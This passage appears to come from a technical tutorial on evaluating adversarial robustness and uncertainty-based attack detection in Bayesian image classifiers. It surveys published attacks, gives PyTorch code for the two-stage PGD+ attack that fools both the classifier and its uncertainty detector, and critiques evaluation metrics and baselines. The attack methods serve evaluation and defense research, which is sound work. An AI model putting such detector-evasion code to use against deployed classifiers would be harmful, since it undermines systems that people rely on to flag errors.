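Here $Z_j(x')_i$ is the logit of network $j$ for class $i$, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ is the lead that $t$ should have over every other class. If $t$ leads clearly in all $K$ networks, it will probably lead in new random passes too, in which case the passes agree and $U$ is small. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

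The attack needed larger changes than it did against an unprotected network. On MNIST the average $\ell_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the change grew fivefold but remained invisible. The attack had no fixed radius, so the 98% can't be compared directly with results at, say, 8/255. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken, because its randomness made a white-box attack almost as hard as an attack on an unseen network.

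### Keep attacking after the label changes

The 75% detection rate has a simple explanation. With two classes, the total uncertainty depends only on the margin between the two logits:

| Margin | Label | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Right | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | Wrong | 0.69 |
| −5 | Wrong | 0.04 |

An attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label stops near a margin of −0.1, where uncertainty is close to its maximum of 0.693. If the attack continues to a margin of −5, uncertainty is as low for the wrong label as it was for the right one at the start.

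In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) attacked the label on CIFAR-10 and found that uncertainty rose until the label changed, then fell steadily. They warn that the usual practice of saving an image as soon as it fools the classifier doesn't suit an attacker who also wants low uncertainty.

AutoAttack follows that practice. The resulting images are suitable for measuring robust accuracy, but they make detection look easier than it is. Evaluators testing a detector should let the attack run for its full number of steps.

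### PGD+: 40 steps against the label and 40 against the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues designed an attack called PGD+ for classifiers that can reject inputs. It works as follows:

1. Record the label that the BNN gives to the unaltered image.
2. Take 40 PGD steps that lower the probability of that label in the mean prediction, drawing 10 posterior samples at each step.
3. From the resulting image, take another 40 steps that lower the total uncertainty.
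4. After every step, including those in the second stage, project the image back to within the radius of the original image.

In PyTorch, with the function `log_mean_prediction` from the section on attack gradients, the core of the attack is short:

```python
y0 = log_mean_prediction(net, x, T=100).argmax(-1)
adv = x.clone()
for stage in ["label", "uncertainty"]:
    for _ in range(40):
        adv.requires_grad_(True)
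        logp = log_mean_prediction(net, adv, T=10)
        if stage == "label":
            goal = F.nll_loss(logp, y0, reduction="sum")
        else:
            goal = (logp.exp() * logp).sum()      # minus the entropy
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(goal, adv)
        adv = adv.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()
        adv = x + (adv - x).clamp(-eps, eps)      # distance from the original
        adv = adv.clamp(0, 1)
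```

The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy usually favours whichever class is already ahead. Starting from an unaltered image, it would make the correct label more certain, but after the first stage a wrong class leads, so the same steps make the error more certain. Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was stronger than both an 80-step attack on the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals. Carlini and Wagner used the same order in 2017 against another detector by Feinman and colleagues, which measures how close an image is to the training data.

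If the second stage measured its changes from the first stage's output, the attack would exceed the radius, as the first published attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere did.

PGD+ doesn't need the true label, which makes it realistic for an attacker, but its first stage may correct the label of an image that the BNN already gets wrong. The evaluator knows the true labels and can skip that stage for those images. If the first stage fails to change a correct label, the second will tend to strengthen it. It's therefore worth checking each image at several points during the attack and counting a success if it gets a wrong label with uncertainty below the threshold at any of those points.

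### The limits of selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues scored detection on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They used total uncertainty to decide which images to reject, then averaged the selective accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose the BNN labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 50%. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to 0%. Rejecting images at random keeps accuracy at 50%.

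Feng and colleagues give 12.5% and 87.5% as the lowest and highest possible averages. These figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the rejection rate grows. It doesn't, because rejection also shrinks the set of images over which accuracy is measured. Take 1,000 images and let the worst detector reject 250 clean ones. Of the remaining 750, the BNN labels 250 correctly, which is 33%, while the straight line gives 25%. For a rejection rate $r$ of up to one half, the correct curves are

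$$\text{worst: } \frac{0.5 - r}{1 - r} \qquad\qquad \text{best: } \frac{0.5}{1 - r}$$

| Rejected | Worst, straight line | Worst, correct curve | Best, straight line | Best, correct curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| 40% | 10% | 17% | 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Beyond 50% the worst curve stays at 0 and the best at 1. The areas under the curves are

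$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5 - r}{1 - r}\,dr = 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.153, \qquad \int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1 - r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.847$$

The true limits are therefore about 15.3% and 84.7%. They follow from the definition of selective accuracy but aren't in the paper. A measured score of 15.3% is the worst possible result, although it would seem almost three points better than the worst case if the lower limit were taken to be 12.5%.

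The limits also depend on accuracy before rejection. If the BNN labels a share $c$ of the mixed set correctly, the lowest possible average is $c + (1-c)\ln(1-c)$ and the highest is $c\,(1 - \ln c)$. A weak attack leaves more images correctly labelled, so it raises the score even if detection doesn't improve. For example, under FGSM the HMC network on MNIST labels about 60% of the mixed set correctly. The highest possible average is then about 91%, and random rejection would score 60%.

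### Results for four ways of training a BNN

Feng and colleagues tested BNNs trained with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference over the weights, and a newer form of variational inference over the functions a network computes. The table gives the average selective accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for a different test, in which half the images are OOD.

| Data and training | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | OOD, no attack | OOD, PGD |
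|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST, variational (weights) | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
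| FashionMNIST, variational (functions) | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

The PGD attack targeted only the label, yet ten of the eleven scores in its column are below 50%. In those ten cases, the networks were on the whole more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, so rejecting by uncertainty was worse than rejecting at random. Forty steps moved the images far enough past the decision boundary that the attack didn't need to target the uncertainty. Under FGSM, the networks were less certain about most attacked images than about clean ones, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM would have concluded that detection works.

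PGD+ lowered nine of the eleven scores further. It was slightly less effective than PGD on the other two, so an evaluator should run both and report the lower score.

The HMC networks did clearly better than the rest. On MNIST, the HMC network scored 60.2% under PGD+, so rejecting by uncertainty removed more errors than random rejection. On FashionMNIST it fell to 41.3%, which is worse than random rejection but far above the minimum. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing and coming quite close to the minimum, which is fair for most rows but not for the HMC network on MNIST.

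It is unclear whether HMC's advantage would survive a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues give no figures for more than 10 posterior samples per step, although a white-box attacker could use all the samples stored for the HMC network. The comparison also covers only a small convolutional network with about 100,000 weights.

Feng and colleagues also suggest that, on larger networks, function-space variational inference withstands strong attacks better than dropout and weight-space variational inference do. The CIFAR-10 results don't support this, because the three methods' scores under PGD+ are within half a point of each other.

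### OOD inputs under attack

For the test in the last two columns, Feng and colleagues mixed familiar images with OOD ones. The OOD images were clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the FashionMNIST networks, and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. Every label for an OOD image counts as wrong. The attack altered only the OOD images, and only to lower the networks' uncertainty about them.

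Without an attack, the MNIST networks scored about 84%, close to the limit of 84.7%. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks scored 15.2% to 15.3%, almost exactly what they would score if they rejected every familiar photograph before rejecting any house numbers. HMC again did better, at 47.2% and 45.1%, but still slightly worse than rejecting at random.

The choice of attack mattered even more here than for adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered the scores by only two to six points, to between 73% and 78%, while PGD reduced them to the minimum.

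Ledda and colleagues found the same reversal with other networks. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks hadn't seen, and attacked the unfamiliar ones. As the attack radius grew, dropout networks and deep ensembles began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

### What AUROC counts

Many papers score detectors with AUROC, the ranking score that Smith and Gal used. If the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, AUROC and selective accuracy agree on which detectors are best and worst. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and an average selective accuracy of 84.7%, and the worst possible detector has 0 and 15.3%. When some attacks fail, the two scores can disagree, because AUROC ignores whether the network's labels are correct.

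A failed attack often leaves an image close to the boundary, where the label is right but the uncertainty is high. AUROC rewards the detector for flagging it. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on failed attacks and 0.45 on successful ones. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 |
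| 60% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.50 |

The detector is equally useless against successful attacks in all three rows. A weak attack only adds easy cases. In a small real example, Smith and Gal's FGSM result fell to chance level when they left out the failed attacks. Failed attacks can also lower AUROC. If a failed attack barely changes an image, the image's uncertainty stays low and AUROC counts it as a miss, although the system has made no error.

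The AUROC also depends on the choice of harmless images. If it is 0.80 against clean images but 0.40 against noisy ones, a set of harmless images that is half noisy gives 0.60, and one that is a tenth noisy gives 0.76. A researcher can raise or lower the score by changing the mixture. It's better to report a separate AUROC for each kind of harmless image, and to report results both for successful attacks alone and for all attacks.

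AUROC also averages over every threshold, including ones nobody could use. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of the detectors they tested, a small network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of the adversarial images made with their own attack, but it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, this detector would raise about 280 false alarms for each adversarial input.

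For a system with a fixed threshold, the most useful number is the share of images on which the attacker gets a wrong label accepted. The evaluator sets the threshold on separate clean images before the attack, for instance so that the system rejects 1% of them. The attack then succeeds on an image only if the label is wrong and the uncertainty is below the threshold. Computing this share doesn't involve mixing clean and attacked images, so the evaluator can't influence it by choosing the proportions. The evaluator should report it with the clean accuracy and the rejection rate, since a system that rejects everything would never accept a wrong label.

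A detector can also score well by responding to a peculiarity of the dataset. One of the ten detectors broke each image into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training data, and looked for unusual weight on the last ones. This worked on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner found that the last components described the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits. Attacks usually brighten these pixels slightly, so an attacker could avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, real and attacked images showed no such difference.

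### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone

Some attackers benefit from changing a classifier's uncertainty estimate without changing its label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a company that lends only to the applicants with the most confident predictions of repayment. A saboteur could make the model most confident about the applicants it misclassifies. The model's accuracy wouldn't change, so a company that monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice the attack.

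The ACE attack computes the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label. It then takes a step that lowers the confidence if the label is right or raises it if the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, ACE tries a smaller one. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 to a correct prediction and 0.60 to a wrong one. After the attack, these might be 0.65 and 0.80. The model still gets one of the two right, but a user who keeps only the more confident prediction now keeps the wrong one.

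The attack works with smaller changes than an ordinary one because the images don't have to cross the boundary between classes. Even a partly successful attack does damage, since the ranking gets worse whenever a wrong prediction moves above a correct one. Galil and El-Yaniv tested networks trained on ImageNet. After the largest change they tried, which was still very small, about 20% of EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack also worked on deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Sometimes attacking the ordinary softmax probability did more damage than attacking the uncertainty measure the system used, so evaluators should try both.

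Whether ACE raises or lowers the confidence depends on the true label, which Feng and colleagues point out a real attacker may not have. An evaluator does have it, so ACE can still test the worst case even though it is limited as a realistic threat.

Ledda and colleagues drop the requirement and distinguish two attacks that apply to every input. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty, and an underconfidence attack raises it. They implemented the overconfidence attack on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

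| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| Minimum variance | Lowers the variance across posterior samples directly |
| Auto-target | Raises the probability of the most likely wrong class |
| Stabilizing | Raises the probability of the class that already leads |

The stabilizing attack usually worked best, even though its loss doesn't contain the variance. If every sample gives the same class a probability close to 1, their predictions can't differ much, so both the variance and the entropy fall. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout exploited the same fact.

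Deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods tested, which surprised Ledda and colleagues. At a radius of 8/255, the variance of an ensemble fell to about $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. One likely reason is that the attacker knew all five members of each ensemble but not the dropout networks' random draws. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles to be more robust but to need more computation.

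Classifiers that don't sample have the same weakness. In a single pass, a Dirichlet model outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class an average probability of one half, but (1, 1) means that the model has almost no evidence about the input, while (50, 50) means that it has strong evidence that the input is ambiguous. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked these parameters and made such models assign high confidence to OOD inputs and low confidence to in-distribution ones. They also found that, with standard training, the models' uncertainty was not a robust way to recognise correct predictions or adversarial examples.

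*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats raising and lowering the uncertainty as one problem. The attacker chooses a target distribution $q$ over the labels and changes the input so that the mean prediction approaches it:

$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{c} q_c \ln \bar p_c(x')$$

The attack raises the entropy if $q$ gives every class the same probability and lowers it if $q$ puts all the probability on one class. The paper tested this on a BNN trained on MNIST, with pictures of the letters A to J as OOD inputs. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, but at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 the entropy-lowering attack also removed nearly all of the difference between digits and letters. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

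Because of this asymmetry, an evaluator who only tries to lower the uncertainty of OOD inputs may miss that an attacker can cause the same confusion more easily by raising the uncertainty of familiar inputs.

Resistance to label attacks also gives the uncertainty estimate some protection, but not reliably. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 published networks trained on adversarial images. For each test image, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30. They excluded one further network, with a gap of 0.15, because its gradients may be masked.

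Their results on unfamiliar images cast doubt on their conclusion that these networks need no separate defense for their uncertainty estimates. They took six of the networks and altered pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes to lower the entropy of the predictions. In the network with the largest gap, the AUROC for recognising these pictures as unfamiliar fell from 0.840 to 0.348, well below chance, although the same network keeps 64% accuracy under label attacks of the same size. In the other five, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. Each network had a single set of weights, so the study doesn't show how a BNN trained on adversarial images would perform.

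### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Detecting adversarial images is only slightly easier than labelling them correctly if computing time doesn't matter, although researchers often turn to detection because it looks easier. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He calls a classifier with a reject option robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the radius $\epsilon$. From any such classifier, one can build another that never rejects and is robust on the same image up to $\epsilon/2$.

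The new classifier receives a possibly altered image $\hat x$ and works like this:

1. If the original classifier accepts $\hat x$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, let $x$ be the unaltered image and suppose the attacker has moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in the second step always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the original classifier accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but

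$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The original classifier correctly labels every image it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. The same idea applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The theorem gives a quick plausibility check. If a paper reports 90% robustness with rejection on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the theorem implies a classifier without rejection that is 90% robust at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best result at that radius without extra training data was about 79%. He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of the papers had mentioned this consequence, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.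 For a BNN on MNIST, a claim to detect attacks at the usual radius of 0.3 deserves as much doubt as a claim to label images correctly at 0.15.

The check can't refute a claim by itself, because the classifier in the proof is computationally inefficient. Its second step searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that a neural network accepts, and nobody knows how to do this reliably in a reasonable time. A good detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier of the same strength does. Tramèr responds that nobody has yet found a way to gain robustness from extra computing time, while there is growing evidence that a lack of training data limits robustness. His construction needs no additional data, so he is as suspicious of a surprisingly robust detector as he is of a surprisingly robust classifier.

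The theorem also doesn't cover needless rejection. Under Tramèr's definition, a system that rejects every slightly altered image still counts as robust, as long as it accepts the unaltered ones. An attacker who wanted to overload its human reviewers would succeed every time. A system that depends on human checks therefore needs a separate test with an attack that raises the uncertainty.

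## Compare with the right baselines

If a BNN keeps 45% accuracy under a well-run attack, the cause may be its uncertainty, training on attacked images, or simply its size. To find out which, the evaluator has to run the same test on baseline models, each chosen to check a different explanation.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network of the same architecture | Does the uncertainty method itself help? | Data, training time and effort spent on tuning |
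| Adversarially trained network | Is the method competitive as a defense? | Training radius and, if possible, clean accuracy |
| Ensemble or larger network of equal cost | Is the gain only due to size? | Computation per prediction and in training |
| Random noise of the same radius | Does the attack do more than an arbitrary change? | Norm and radius |
| Plain confidence score | Does the special uncertainty measure add anything? | Network, attack and test images |

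Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version and keeps updating the attack as the network learns:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; w)\Big]$$

A claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust needs an ordinary network as its baseline. A new defense also has to beat adversarial training, because that is what a user would otherwise choose. According to Feng and colleagues, only robustness results achieved with adversarial training have held up over time at the usual perturbation radii.

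### BNNs against ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same architectures as their BNNs and attacked both at the usual radii. The MNIST and FashionMNIST results are for a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
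|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational (weights) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational (functions) | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

On CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference scores 43.9% under FGSM, and the ordinary network scores 24.0%. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would report a gain of about 20 points, but under PGD the gap shrinks to half a point.

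A weak attack can also exaggerate a method's vulnerability relative to its baseline. On MNIST, a network with weight-space variational inference has 2.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 37.2% for a network without it. Under PGD, both have about 1% or less.

FGSM takes a single step, so its success depends on how close to linear the loss is across the whole radius. Training methods differ in how linear they make the loss, even when nearly every image has an adversarial example within that radius. Both FGSM figures are only upper bounds, so we can't infer the difference between the true values from the difference between these figures.

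Under PGD, the ordinary network scores slightly higher than every BNN on MNIST and FashionMNIST. All the scores are below the 10% that guessing would achieve, so this difference is no reason to prefer ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in robust accuracy. They ran HMC only on the small network, so their results don't show how a large HMC-trained network would compare.

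When a strong attack leaves every model with very low accuracy, it is better to spread the scores out by reducing the radius than by choosing a weaker attack. A smaller radius gives the network an easier task, whereas a weaker attack makes the score less reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities, used FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack left nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy. In two of its training setups, robustness improved under these weaker attacks but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

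### Random noise and plain confidence

Feng and colleagues included a noise control in their detection test. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack radius hardly lowered selective accuracy, while PGD cut it sharply. The damage therefore came from the direction of the change, not its size. At about a third of the pixels, the noise even exceeded the attack radius, which PGD had to stay within.

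The random-sign attack from the vanishing-gradient experiments stays exactly within the limit. If it does more harm than PGD, as it did in those experiments, PGD needs to be fixed before any comparison between models makes sense.

A plain confidence score, such as the highest softmax probability or the entropy of the prediction, is the detector baseline that takes the least compute, since every classifier already has one. Feng and colleagues' detection tests show that Bayesian uncertainty fails under attack. They don't include an ordinary network, so they don't show whether Bayesian uncertainty does better or worse than the entropy of a single network.

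Research on uncertainty attacks has the opposite gap. Ledda and colleagues note that nearly all of it uses scores from networks with one set of weights. They say this is because Bayesian models are unpopular among people who work on adversarial training, so robust networks that also estimate epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

### Ensembles and larger networks of equal cost

A BNN that averages 100 posterior samples runs the network 100 times per prediction. With the same computation, a user could run an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks or a single, much larger one. Feng and colleagues compared their BNNs with an ordinary network that runs only once. This comparison favours the BNNs, so the fact that they showed no advantage is stronger evidence that they have none. If a BNN had done better, they would have needed a baseline that used as much computation to rule out the extra computation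 as the reason.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared deep ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy, though not under adversarial attack. They found that one larger network could reproduce an ensemble's gains in both uncertainty estimation and robustness to natural shifts in the data. Diversity among the members, by any measure they used, did not meaningfully improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimates on OOD inputs. An ensemble's performance on those inputs depended strongly on its performance on in-distribution inputs.

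*Strength in Numbers* (2018) studied how robustness to attacks depends on memory and running time. Ensembles were not very robust on their own, but they became robust when they were adversarially trained as one model, with each training attack targeting all the members together. More computation or a larger model also increased robustness, so beating one of its own members is an easy test for an adversarially trained ensemble. A harder test is to beat a single network that has as many weights as the whole ensemble and was trained on equally strong attacks.

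### Adv-BNN and the missing ten points

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, combined adversarial training with a BNN that has a separate normal distribution for each weight. Training alternates between two steps. PGD looks for the change to each image that most lowers the average log-probability of the correct label. The training algorithm then adjusts the weight distribution $q$ to raise that value again:

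$$\max_q \; \sum_i \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, sets how strongly training pulls $q$ towards it.

Liu and colleagues chose their baselines carefully. They compared a BNN trained adversarially with an undefended network, a BNN without adversarial training, an ordinary network with adversarial training, and a network that adds random noise to its layers. They reasoned that if combining a BNN with adversarial training worked better than using either alone, both must contribute.

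The BNN alone gave no protection. Images made to fool an ordinary network did about 85% as much damage to the BNN as images made for the BNN itself, and the reverse was also true. The combination, however, seemed far better than adversarial training alone. These are the accuracies under PGD, in per cent:

| Data and radius | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
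| STL-10, 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| STL-10, 0.07 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

STL-10 contains larger colour photographs than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet.

The attack drew one new set of weights at each PGD step. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and they found that going from 20 steps to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy. This does not show that the attack converged, because if the step size stays fixed, the most recent draws keep moving the image however long the attack runs. The weakness was the number of draws per step, which the check did not vary.

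Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the STL-10 test with the published models, but averaged the attack's gradient over several weight draws at each step. Zimmermann also used better training settings for the adversarially trained ordinary network and trained a new Adv-BNN on the averaged attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Standard PGD is enough for the ordinary networks because they have no random weights.

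| Network | Clean | 0.035, standard or one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, standard or one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original settings | 63.2 | 27.4 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, retrained | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At the smaller radius, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. The stronger attack reduced that margin by 7.3 points and the better baseline reduced it by another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At the larger radius, Adv-BNN went from 14.1 points ahead to 2.2 behind. If Zimmermann had corrected only the attack, Adv-BNN would still have led by 2.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.6 at the larger.

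However, retuning lowered the baseline's accuracy on unaltered images from 63.2% to 53.9%. Adv-BNN is about equally robust at the smaller radius and scores 59.9% on unaltered images. Adversarial training often raises accuracy on attacked images but lowers it on unaltered ones, so a fairer comparison would include several ordinary networks with different trade-offs between the two.

Retraining on the averaged attack recovered some robustness. The new Adv-BNN scored 31.2% and 13.4%, slightly more than the retuned baseline, with almost the same clean accuracy. Zimmermann concedes that tuning alone could explain such a small advantage, and the results have no error bars. The averaged attack also targets the average loss, which is weaker than attacking the mean prediction, so the stronger attack might lower both BNNs' scores further.

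Problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. The STL-10 result makes the gains on those datasets doubtful but doesn't show how much of them would remain under the same test.

Feng and colleagues also object that Adv-BNN replaces the training data with attacked images, so its weight distribution no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. Even a real gain in robustness would therefore not be evidence for Bayesian inference itself. They add that earlier work on adversarially trained BNNs measured only label accuracy and did not test whether the uncertainty estimates remained reliable under attack.

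### Training against a distribution of attacks

*Adv-BNN* trained against the worst change that one attack could find. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attacker's choice as uncertain and trains a BNN on a whole distribution of attacks. For weights $w$, the probability of the label becomes an average over the altered images $x'$ that an attacker might produce:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'$$

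The main version, MIX, adds only random noise to 40% of its training samples. The rest come from one-step attacks with three losses, one of which targets the entropy. In another version, NN50, a second neural network learns to produce the attacks. A third defense works at prediction time instead of changing training. It compares the input with stored training images to estimate which clean image the attacker started from.

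The paper tested these defenses on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2, with these accuracies in per cent:

| BNN | Clean | One step | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 |
| MIX | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 |
| NN50 | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 |
| Estimating the clean image | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 |

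The adversarially trained baseline that MIX appears to beat by 56 points under PGD was trained only on one-step attacks. As *Strength in Numbers* points out, a network can overfit to the procedure that generates its training attacks. Standard adversarial training uses many-step PGD, but the comparison doesn't include a network trained that way.

The model in the third row is a more useful baseline. It also trains on an even mix of attacked and unattacked images, but adds Gaussian noise. This simple change accounts for 53 of the 56 points. The remaining three are less than the noise-trained model's standard deviation of six points across test sets, so MIX's more varied attacks may add little.

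Every model in the table is a BNN, so the results can't show whether an ordinary network trained on the same images would do as well.

The attacks are only partly suited to the models. The paper doesn't say how many posterior samples the attacks use per step, which was the weak point of the *Adv-BNN* evaluation. The second stage of the paper's PGD+ is also designed to raise entropy, whereas Feng and colleagues' original lowers it. Raising entropy moves many images back towards the decision boundary, and some regain their correct label. This would explain why the undefended BNN scores 53% under PGD+ but 6% under plain PGD. The PGD column is the relevant one for label accuracy.

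The defense that estimates the clean image has the highest score under PGD, but an attacker who knows about this step would compute the gradient through it. The paper describes its attacks as white-box but doesn't say whether they include this gradient. The defense also takes 2,470 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary BNN prediction, so a baseline with the same running time could be about 1,500 times as large.

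### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares a newer method with much better baselines, but its set of attacks is incomplete. The method adversarially trains a Dirichlet model, whose outputs $\alpha_c$ give both the class probabilities, $\alpha_c / \sum_k \alpha_k$, and the amount of evidence behind them, $\sum_k \alpha_k$.

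Their method, EV-AT, looks for the altered image $x'$ whose outputs differ most from those for the original, then trains the network to reduce that difference:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L_{\text{clean}}(\alpha(x), y) + \beta\, D\big(\ln \alpha(x),\, \ln \alpha(x')\big)\Big]$$

The measure $D$ compares the logarithms of the outputs. If no logarithm changes by more than $\rho$, the total evidence changes by at most a factor of $e^\rho$ and each class probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. Keeping $D$ small is therefore meant to stabilise both the label and the uncertainty.

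Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training. All the networks had the same architecture, data augmentation, training length and radius, and each result is an average over three training runs. The strongest competitors, TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, also penalise differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Like EV-AT, they perturb the weights during training as well as the images.

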